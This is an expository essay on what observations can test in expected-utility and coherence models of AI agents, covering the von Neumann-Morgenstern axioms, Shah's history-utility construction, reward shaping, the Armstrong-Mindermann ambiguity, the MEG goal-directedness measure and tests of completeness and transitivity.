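# What observation can test in expected-utility and coherence models of AI agents

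## The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and what makes an assumption testable

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. It describes an agent that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to solve the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble whose expected winnings are infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Two centuries later, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences between gambles. They proved that if those preferences obey a short list of conditions (the axioms), there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does.

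Many arguments about AI agents rest on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, so it matters what could show that a given agent violates the theorem's axioms. Some axioms conflict with choices we can easily imagine observing, while others are compatible with any finite record of behaviour.

### Lotteries, the four axioms and the theorem

An outcome is one of the things that can result from a choice, such as a parcel arriving today. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. If L and N are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αL + (1−α)N is the lottery that yields L with probability α and N otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities through reduces a mixture to a single lottery over outcomes, and the theory treats the two as the same object. The notation therefore can't represent the preferences of an agent that cares whether chance operates in one stage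 or two, even before any axiom is applied.

Write L ≽ M if the agent finds L at least as good as M (weak preference), L ≻ M if it prefers L (strict preference), and L ~ M if each is at least as good as the other (indifference). The axioms, for all lotteries L, M and N, are these:

- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
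- Independence: for every α above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M exactly when αL + (1−α)N ≽ αM + (1−α)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1−α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1−β)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst beats the middle lottery, and some other mixture loses to it.

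Indifference is a judgement that two options are equally good, which differs from being unable to compare them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana from someone who cannot compare justice and mercy. The completeness axiom allows the first case but rules out the second.

The usual argument for independence uses a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If it landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chooses; if tails, it gets L or M. The agent's choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so it should choose as it would between L and M alone. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives this argument. As printed there, the axiom includes probabilities of 0 and 1. Taken literally, that would make the agent indifferent between all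 options, because when L and M have zero probability, both mixtures are just N. The paper also states continuity differently, requiring that some mixture of L and N be exactly as good as M. Given the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if". An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

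L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: a + bu, with b above zero, represents the same preferences, and no other kind of function does.

Suppose a parcel can arrive today (x), tomorrow (y) or never (z), and the agent ranks them in that order. Suppose also that it is indifferent between y for certain and the lottery 0.8x + 0.2z. Set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, which is a free choice of scale. The indifference then fixes u(y) at 0.8, and with it every other comparison. Take K = 0.3x + 0.4y + 0.3z against M = 0.6x + 0.4z. K has expected utility 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 and M has 0.60, so the agent must prefer K. Replacing u by 10 + 20u gives utilities of 30, 26 and 10 and expected values of 22.4 and 22, with the same verdict. Squaring u keeps the three outcomes in order but gives K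 only 0.556 against 0.6 for M, so the squared function no longer represents the agent. (What this uniqueness says about the size of utility differences is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Some writers on AI use the theorem to model an agent. Bowling and colleagues study the claim from reinforcement learning that all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. They treat the four axioms, plus a fifth about time, as conditions on goals, whether the goals belong to the agent or to its designer. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recommends utility functions for future AI systems, arguing that incomplete or intransitive preferences do not support the choice of a most preferred outcome. Other writers use the theorem in predicting that capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms, because agents that violate them are open to exploitation (a coherence argument,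 examined in the section on money pumps). No observation can falsify a designer's decision to adopt the axioms as a specification, but a prediction about how trained systems will behave must rule out some observable behaviour to be testable.

### Testable content

The testable content of an assumption is the set of possible finite observations that it rules out. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) makes this idea exact using mathematical logic. It starts from a set of observable relations, such as "the agent weakly prefers x to y". A dataset is a finite set of options together with the relations observed among them. A theory is a class of full descriptions of the relations that might hold among options, such as all the complete and transitive rankings. A dataset falsifies the theory if none of these descriptions contains it.

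If nobody offered the agent a choice between x and z, the dataset has no entry for that pair. This is different from an entry recording that the agent does not weakly prefer x to z. Chambers and colleagues use a separate symbol for an observed absence of preference. Here, x ⋡ y means that the dataset records that the agent does not weakly prefer x to y.

Their main result concerns theories that make only falsifiable claims. A theory is of this kind exactly when one can write it as a list of sentences that each have the form

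for all x₁, …, xₙ: not (observation 1 and observation 2 and … and observation m).

Transitivity fits the form: for all x, y and z, not (x ≽ y and y ≽ z and x ⋡ z). So does completeness: for all x and y, not (x ⋡ y and y ⋡ x). In outline, the proof is that a finite dataset excluded by a theory is a conjunction of observations, so its exclusion is one sentence of the required form. Conversely, any violation of such a sentence consists of finitely many observations. When a theory also makes claims that no data could refute, its empirical content consists of all the sentences of this form that follow from it. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014), the published version, defines that content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to the original.

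A violation of this kind also stays a violation when more data come in. Herbert Simon had earlier asked for this property in *Fit, Finite, and Universal Axiomatization of Theories*, where he called it irrevocable testability. Once observations have falsified a theory, no new observation can reverse that result.

If the data do not cover every pair of options, testing for a complete and transitive ranking requires a prohibition for chains of every length: no cycle of weak preferences may include a strict one. Suppose a record contains only a ≽ b, b ≽ c, c ≽ d and a ⋡ d. No three of these options break the transitivity sentence above, yet no complete and transitive ranking fits all four entries. The 2010 working paper gives only the three-option sentence when it lists the content of utility maximisation, which is enough if the data cover every pair.

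Finite data cannot distinguish the hypothesis that an agent maximises a utility function from the hypothesis that its preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose an agent compares pairs of quantities by the first quantity and uses the second only to break ties. No real-valued utility function represents this lexicographic ranking on the whole plane, but every finite sample of the agent's choices fits one. This equivalence applies to utility that only ranks options; the expected-utility form does add content, as the parcel example shows. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, identify what the utility function adds to complete and transitive preferences: there must be a countable set of options such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one option to another, some member of the set separates the two. An observer could refute this only by checking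 every countable set of options, which would never end.

### Why some logical forms are out of reach

An either-or statement is refutable only if one can observe the failure of both halves. "P or Q" is the denial of "not-P and not-Q", so it takes the form that Chambers and colleagues require when the data can include both not-P and not-Q. Their example is the near-tautology that, for any pair, either x ≽ y or x ⋡ y. A counterexample would be a pair for which neither holds, but an observer can only find a pair with no entry yet. Completeness is also an either-or statement, and it is testable only when the data can include x ⋡ y.

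*The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using completeness as its example. It argues that sentences outside the prohibited-conjunction form can also have empirical content, and that the problem comes from the relation economists choose to start with. "Revealed preferred" contains an implicit "there is" (there is some observation in which the agent showed the preference), but one can start instead from a relation that an observer can check case by case. This looks like a dispute about vocabulary more than about evidence. Either way, an observer who wants to refute completeness needs a way to detect that a preference is absent.

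Statements of the form "for all, there exists" have a different problem. No number of failed acids can refute "For every metal there is an acid that dissolves it", because the next one might work. Continuity has this form. If an agent prefers L to M and M to N, but chooses M over the mixture 0.999L + 0.001N, it might still accept a mixture with more weight on L.

The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that this form makes the whole hypothesis of maximisation irrefutable, since it amounts to "for every decision maker there is something they maximise". Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, showed that the argument fails. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers α to β, weakly prefers β to γ and weakly prefers γ to α. A utility function V would then have to satisfy V(α) > V(β) ≥ V(γ) ≥ V(α), which is impossible. This contradiction rules out every candidate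 for V at once, so there is no need to search for one. "There exists" ranges here over theoretical functions rather than over observable things, as it does in the metal example.

Even then, whether a hypothesis is testable depends on the order of its quantifiers. Mongin takes from Simon the hypothesis that there is one constant k such that y = kx in every observation. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5) refute it, since they require k = 2 and k = 2.5. If the order is reversed, so that each observation may have its own k, the same pairs no longer refute it. Similarly, observation can refute the claim that one utility function fits all of an agent's choices, but not the claim that for each choice there is a utility function that fits it. Mongin left the general theory of such cases open. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, later proved a sufficient condition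 for a theory's revealed-preference formulation to have universal implications.

### What a single choice reveals

The argument so far has assumed that the data can show strict preferences, but a choice alone does not. If an agent picks A when B is also available, we can infer only that A was not worse (A ≽ B), because an indifferent agent might have picked either.

Chambers and colleagues prove that if weak preference is the only observable relation, no dataset can refute the hypothesis that preferences are complete and transitive. An agent that is indifferent between all options fits any such dataset, because it finds every option at least as good as every other. This agent also satisfies independence and continuity, since if every outcome has utility 5, every lottery has expected utility 5. So if choices reveal only weak preference, any sequence of choices is consistent with all four axioms.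 Mongin's cycle does refute transitivity, but one of its entries is that the consumer does *not* find β at least as good as α, which a choice alone cannot establish.

A small payment can distinguish strict preference from indifference. Let B⁺ be B plus one cent, and suppose the agent prefers having the cent, so that B⁺ ≻ B. If the agent still picks A over B⁺, then A ≽ B⁺ ≻ B, and A ≻ B follows by transitivity. A test of transitivity doesn't have to assume that last step. If the agent picks A over B⁺, B over C⁺ and C over A⁺, its preferences form the cycle A ≽ B⁺ ≻ B ≽ C⁺ ≻ C ≽ A⁺ ≻ A, which already violates transitivity. The test does require that the agent values the cent.

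Economists who study purchases get strictness from a different assumption. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes tests of this kind for language models, using a theorem by Sydney Afriat about choices from budgets. The theorem covers agents for whom every bundle of goods has a strictly better bundle close by. Suppose such an agent has $10, two goods cost $1 each, and it buys five of each. Four of each would have cost $8, so the agent could also have afforded the bundles close to that one. At least one of those is strictly better than four of each, and the agent chose five of each when it could have had that better bundle. Five of each is therefore strictly better than four of each. The assumption about nearby bundles rules out total indifference before any purchase is observed.

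### Tests of several assumptions at once

The value of a cent and the desirability of nearby bundles are auxiliary assumptions, which a test relies on in addition to the axiom being tested. Every test also depends on the agent understanding the options as the experimenter meant them and keeping the same preferences from one question to the next. For language models, Andrews adds that the tester should fix a role for each batch of questions, because answers given as a retirement investor need not cohere with answers given as a grocery shopper.

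A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one, as *Deborah Redman on Popper* (2010) explains. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem. Müller (2004) takes a similar view of the economic theory of demand in *Autodetermination in Microeconomics*, arguing that its empirical content can only be determined by taking the theory as a whole, and that the whole theory implies false factual claims.

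A two-line symbolic example from Chambers and colleagues shows how assumptions combine. In one concrete version, T₁ is the assumption that the agent understands every question, and the data can show that it understood a question but never that it failed to. T₂ is the assumption that the agent never gives a dominated answer (one that is worse by its own preferences than another available answer) to a question it understands. No dataset can refute T₁, and only a dominated answer to a question the agent demonstrably understood can refute T₂. But any dominated answer refutes the two together, so adding the untestable T₁ to T₂ increases the number of observations that count as refutations. A defender of T₂ can respond to such a refutation by giving up T₁. An experimenter can make that response harder to justify by checking an auxiliary assumption separately, for example by repeating a question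 to see whether the answer is stable.

### Axioms that the representation implies, and axioms that serve the proof

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the general project behind representation theorems as finding out which empirical observations can usefully be recoded, in some reasonably unique way, as familiar mathematical structures such as the real numbers. Mathematicians who prove these theorems make another distinction among their assumptions, between necessary and structural axioms. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), call an axiom necessary if it follows from the existence of the numerical representation. A structural axiom does not follow from it, but guarantees that there are enough objects of the right kinds for the proof to work.

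All four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are necessary for an expected-utility representation on the full set of lotteries. Completeness and transitivity hold because real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. Independence holds because the expected utility of αL + (1−α)N is α times that of L plus (1−α) times that of N, and the N term cancels when this mixture is compared with αM + (1−α)N. Continuity holds because, if L, M and N have expected utilities 1, 0.8 and 0, a mixture of L and N is preferred to M when the weight on L is above 0.8 and is worse than M when the weight is below 0.8. But a necessary axiom may still be untestable, as continuity is, because no finite dataset can contradict it.

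The structural assumption is in the phrase "for all lotteries", which requires the agent to have preferences over every mixture, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever offer. If we consider only the three sure outcomes in the parcel example, the utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 still represent the agent's preferences, but continuity fails because the mixtures it requires are not among the options. Andrews also points out that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options, and therefore recommends testing language models with theorems about finite datasets. If a model's answers meet the conditions of such a theorem, no further test of those answers can show that the model is irrational in the theorem's sense.

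Dropping a structural assumption can change what a theory excludes. In 1970, Ernest Adams, Robert Fagot and Richard Robinson defined two theories as empirically equivalent if both are consistent with the same observational statements of a chosen type. Chambers and colleagues believe this was the first formal work on empirical content. By that standard, assuming that an agent has preferences over all mixtures can add empirical content. Suppose an agent strictly prefers each of three outcomes to a coin flip between the other two: a ≻ ½b + ½c, b ≻ ½a + ½c and c ≻ ½a + ½b. No lottery occurs in more than one of these choices, and if the agent has no other preferences, the choices violate neither transitivity nor independence. If the agent has preferences over all mixtures, however, independence and transitivity require it to strictly prefer an equal mixture of the three chosen lotteries to an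 equal mixture of the three rejected ones. Both mixtures are the same lottery, a one-third chance of each outcome, and an agent cannot strictly prefer a lottery to itself, so the theory now excludes the three choices.

An assumption that no data could refute gains no support when the theory containing it passes a test. Paul Samuelson made this point against Milton Friedman's view that the truth of a theory's assumptions does not matter, and Chambers and colleagues restate it. Samuelson thought that one should then prefer the weaker theory, which keeps only the testable content. If a language model answered ten thousand questions without a single violation, that would be good evidence that it obeys the prohibitions its answers could have broken, but no evidence that its preferences are continuous.

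## How the choice of outcomes decides whether any behaviour can be ruled out

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem works with any set of outcomes, so anyone applying it to a real agent has to choose one. For a robot, the outcomes might be the rooms it can end up in, or complete records of everything it saw and did on the way. Some behaviour contradicts the axioms if the outcomes are rooms, but no behaviour does if they are complete records.

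### Utility over whole histories

Suppose an agent repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions, and a policy gives the agent's next action after every possible partial history. For any policy π, we can treat whole histories as the outcomes and define u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would have taken at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π is certain to get utility 1, which is the maximum, so π maximises expected utility. In a deterministic environment, where π produces a single history, it is enough to assign utility 1 to that history and 0 to all others.

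Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that highly capable agents will look to us like expected-utility maximisers, that such maximisers are dangerous, and that highly capable agents are therefore dangerous. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that the first step is vacuous if utility can depend on whole histories. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that looks up its actions in a randomly generated table. All three maximise the expectation of some utility function, but none of them seems to be pursuing a goal. (Shah leaves "goal-directed" to intuition.)

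His version of the construction gives a reward of 1 for each step where the action matches the policy. If an episode can end early, an agent might get more reward by deviating once to prolong it. Giving no reward after the first deviation fixes this.

Shah also applied the point to the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If utility is 1 for some histories and 0 for others, mistakenly giving a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe is a slight error that does no harm. The worry makes sense for utility functions that get a high-level concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences reflecting reality, but those are a very particular kind of utility function.

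Shah argues that the theorem excludes nothing here because most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an observer of a deterministic history sees no probabilities. The only remaining requirement is that the agent rank histories consistently, and any single history is compatible with some consistent ranking. Adding lotteries to the experiment still rules out no behaviour if the history also records the agent's choices. Suppose an agent picks L over M, but then picks a mixture containing M over the same mixture with L in M's place. These choices violate independence if the outcomes are prizes and the preferences are strict. But if the outcomes are histories, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent made exactly those choices and 0 to all others, whatever prizes it received.

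### Replies that restrict the outcomes

Several replies accept the construction but dispute how much follows from it. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduced the argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. He called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah more directly. By goal-directed she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her claim is about how agents tend to change,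 so it belongs with the section on money pumps. It is compatible with the claim in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any observed history is consistent with coherence.

Coherence has consequences once we restrict what utility can depend on. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* looks for such consequences in a deliberately simple environment. In another simple case, a robot can reach the kitchen or the garage for free from either of two junctions. It goes to the kitchen from the first junction and to the garage from the second. If the outcome is just the room it ends up in, we need u(kitchen) ≥ u(garage) and u(garage) ≥ u(kitchen), so the robot must be indifferent. If it also gives up a cent that it values to make the same choice at each junction, no utility function over rooms and money fits, provided a cent is worth the same with either room.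 If the outcome includes the junction where the robot started, a utility function can fit these choices.

A utility function over "world states" can do everything a utility function over histories can if the states are detailed enough to contain a log of what the agent has done, or physical traces from which one could reconstruct a log. Restricting utility to world states can therefore rule out behaviour only if the states leave out most of the detail. But they can leave out too much, since whether an agent kept a promise, for example, depends on more than how the world looks at the end. Shah concedes that the theorem can be more interesting for snapshots of the world and that snapshots can't capture everything we care about, but he objects that nobody has derived the restriction from the theorem.

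A restriction could instead come from knowing how the agent was built. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, defines utility over whole trajectories and then asks why we should expect an agent to maximise it. It says a theory that predicts an agent's effective utility function from its training pipeline would be an important advance. With such a theory, we could predict the utility function before observing the agent's behaviour, so the behaviour could refute the prediction.

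### Preference cycles and Broome's rule

Philosophers met the same problem with ordinary human choices. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

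If there are three outcomes, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. But he can say that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. With four outcomes, his choices fit this ranking:

home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down mountaineering).

The same method can make any cycle of choices consistent with maximising utility, as long as "B when A was available" can count as a separate outcome. Outcomes can also be distinguished by date. An agent that forever pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A then maximises a utility function that gives B the highest utility on the first day, C on the second and A on the third, and repeats this pattern.

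Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care which holiday he turned down, there are four outcomes and no cycle. If it is not, there are only three, and he is being irrational. Under this rule, transitivity rules out some behaviour, but only in combination with a view about which differences justify a preference, and an experimenter cannot infer that view from the choices.

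Followers of David Hume object to this part, since they think reason places no such demands on what people care about. Broome replied that they then cannot use transitivity to criticise anyone's choices. Maurice's defence depends on preferring one way of staying at home to another, and nobody could offer him a direct choice between the two. James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), agreed that fine distinctions threaten to empty the axioms of content, but wanted to settle the matter by which differences the agent cares about. One can ask Maurice whether he was thinking of cowardice when he chose, and if he wasn't, the cycle counts against him.

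Dreier's approach seems easier to use for testing an AI system, because it doesn't require a theory of which preferences are rational for that system. It does require trusting the agent's reports about its reasons. An experimenter might look for behavioural evidence instead, by letting Maurice pay to have mountaineering removed from the list. But staying at home after paying to avoid temptation could count as another outcome.

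### Rewards that fit the same policy

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number r(s, a, s′) each time the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

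A reward function r that is 0 everywhere fits every policy, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. This is the total indifference described in the previous section, and one can exclude it by assumption.

A less trivial ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any bounded function Φ on states, called a potential, and replace r by

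r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose a robot goes from a hall through a corridor to a kitchen, where the run ends. Suppose also that the corridor has a potential of 5 and the other two places have 0. Entering the corridor then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the robot's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two changes cancel. The robot behaves as it did before, although someone who read the shaped rewards as a list of what it likes would conclude that it likes being in the corridor. The theorem's uniqueness result still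 holds, because for a fixed starting state shaping adds the same constant to the utility of every whole trajectory, even though the rewards for single steps can vary much more freely.

Both of these ambiguities assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It treats a policy π as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, a rule for turning rewards into policies, so that π = p(R). Every planner has an anti-planner, defined by p⁻(R) = p(−R), and therefore p⁻(−R) = p(R) = π. If p is a perfect maximiser, the same behaviour could come from an agent that wants R and always succeeds, or from one that wants the opposite of R and always does the worst thing for itself. Observing the policy cannot distinguish the two, even if the observer knows what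 the agent would do in every situation.

### Simple rewards, simple descriptions and new environments

One way to make the model rule out behaviour again is to limit what a reward can depend on. Some limit is necessary because, as Bowling and colleagues show, the four axioms already guarantee that some reward function represents the agent's goals if a reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for a new step is then the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. Computing such a reward may require remembering the entire past. The usual restriction is to Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience, such as its current state and action.

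Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives examples, treating a task as an ordering over policies. Suppose an environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the agent can go left or right in each. The task is to go the same way in both states, so "left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable and the two mixed policies are not. With a Markov reward, a policy's return is a number for its action in the first state plus a number for its action in the second. The returns of the two acceptable policies therefore have the same sum as those of the two mixed policies. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both mixed policies must be optimal too, so the reward fails to express the task.

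Bowling and colleagues identify the conditions preferences must meet for a Markov reward to exist. Under their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same first step t before two histories A and B multiplies the utility gap between them by γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The shared step can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. An agent that prefers coffee to tea, but after a coffee would rather have tea next, therefore has no Markov reward over drinks, whatever the discount. However, a Markov reward becomes possible if the agent's observations include what it has already drunk. The axiom can therefore rule out behaviour only if the tester fixes the list of states beforehand.

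We can also limit how complicated the utility function can be. Suppose an agent faces 30 situations with two actions in each, which allows about a billion policies. There are only 2,047 descriptions of at most 10 bits, so at most 2,047 of those policies can be the unique optimum of a utility function with such a short description. This rules out nearly all policies, including nearly all random tables. The twitching robot is not ruled out, since "1 for each twitch" is a very short description. Shah expected that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

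Simplicity helps much less in identifying what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the unwanted explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. One is a perfect planner with a reward for doing whatever π does. Another is a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to their description, so the anti-planner is nearly as simple as the planner.

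Another kind of test is to observe the agent in a new environment. "The mouse wants cheese" makes a prediction about a new maze, whereas a utility function that gives 1 to one observed history does not. New environments can also rule out some shaped rewards. Suppose an observer writes the corridor bonus as a reward for pressing the button that opens the corridor door, and an experimenter then rewires the button to open a cupboard. The bonus no longer cancels, so the shaped reward may predict the wrong behaviour. If the reward can depend on where the agent arrives, however, the bonus still cancels after any rewiring. The anti-planner with the negated reward makes the same predictions as the planner in every environment, so only an assumption about how the agent plans can exclude it.

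In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied the limits of such experiments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites their work and states that identifying a goal from behaviour requires full observability, an agent that acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. It describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, and therefore also looks for representations of the goal inside the model.

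### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

One can ask how well a particular utility function predicts a system's behaviour, rather than whether some utility function fits it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of this kind, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

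The running example for MEG is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The candidate utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. A competent mouse can make mistakes, so a perfect maximiser would be too strict a model. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, MEG therefore uses the most random policy that achieves it. In this example, these policies choose each move with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The parameter β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and larger values put more weight on the better move.

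MEG then finds the β that best predicts the actual behaviour, and compares its predictions with uniform guessing:

MEG = average log-probability under the best model − average log-probability under uniform guessing.

For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which gives that move a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Uniform guessing scores log ½ ≈ −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and actions, because a longer task gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, so a raw score of 0.69 would be below the maximum in a long maze.

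Fitting β also removes a dependence on the unit of utility. With β fixed at 1, as in a naive use of an earlier method, the average log-probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13. Doubling the utilities changes this to −0.018, although the doubled utilities represent the same preferences. MEG gives the same score in both cases.

Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MEG is therefore subject to the Armstrong-Mindermann ambiguity. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative for a policy that does worse than random, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. Using the signed version means assuming that an agent that does badly by a utility function is not trying to maximise it.

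An agent's MEG still depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function is defined over. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function that depends only on getting the cheese predicts its behaviour better than chance, and its MEG is 0. If the utility function instead assigns 1 to going left, the same mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to unknown utility functions by taking the best predictor from a specified class. If that class contains every function of the history, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes Shah's construction. A high score is therefore evidence of a goal only if the class is narrow enough that the agent could have scored low.

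Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this sort that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each possibility groups the outcomes differently. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that random and optimal movement become indistinguishable. MEG is 0 there if only the mouse's fate counts, which seems right, though a model that also counted the route could give a different value. They are right that the result depends on the model, but once a tester has specified the outcomes and the utility functions, whether the behaviour fits them is a factual question.

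Computation is a separate concern. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model a task instead of searching for a utility function. In a simulated world of blocks, the paper first measures the abilities the task needs, such as measuring the blocks, and estimates how well the model could do if it used them fully. A score of 1 means the model performed at that level, and 0 means it did no better than random. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes the best use of its measurements. A low score counts against the claim that the model is fully pursuing the assigned task, provided the estimate of its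 abilities is right. The model may still be pursuing another goal that the tester did not specify.

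## Completeness and transitivity

Completeness and transitivity both concern simple comparisons between options. Once the tester has fixed the outcomes, transitivity rules out some records of choice. Completeness is harder to test because an agent can choose an option without preferring it.

### What a forced choice shows

To refute completeness, an observer must find a pair of options for which neither is at least as good as the other to the agent (A ⋡ B and B ⋡ A). Philosophers call this a preferential gap. A single forced choice can't reveal a gap, because the agent must name A or B whether or not it can compare them. For example, a language model that must answer with one of two letters will produce a letter even if it has no preference.

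Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, report that economists commonly believe that preferences inferred from choices must be complete. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that choosing x when y is available shows that a person finds x at least as good as y only if her preferences are complete. If they are incomplete, she might choose x while undecided between the two, so the choice shows only that she doesn't strictly prefer y.

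An agent that cannot compare any two different options fits every record of forced choices, as does an agent that is indifferent between all options. Adding a cent to one option rules out total indifference, but not widespread gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose essays A, B and C are good in different ways. The agent prefers each essay with a cent attached (A⁺, B⁺ and C⁺) to the same essay without it, but cannot compare different essays, with or without the cent. It may then pick A over B⁺, B over C⁺ and C over A⁺. If its preferences were complete, these choices would form a cycle that transitivity forbids. Because its preferences are incomplete, the choices violate neither transitivity nor any preference it has. The record therefore rules out preferences that are both complete and transitive, but it doesn't show that the agent's preferences are intransitive.

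### Cycles and missing comparisons

A tester might count a preference as strict only if the agent makes the same choice every time. Once some strict preferences are established, transitivity rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. If some pairs are missing from the record, checking three options at a time can miss such cycles.

Take the record A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, from a tester who never asked about A and C or about B and D. Asking about A and C would turn up a shorter cycle:

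- If the agent says A ≽ C, then C ≻ D ≻ A ≽ C is a cycle of three.
- If it says C ≽ A, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≽ A is a cycle of three.

The same method cuts any longer cycle down, so checking every trio is enough if the data contain a weak preference for every pair. With 100 options, however, this means 4,950 pairs. A tester who can only ask about some of them doesn't have to list the possible cycles of every length. It is enough to take each strict preference A ≻ B and check whether any chain of recorded preferences leads from B back to A. (How often language models produce cycles is a question for the section on tests of the axioms.)

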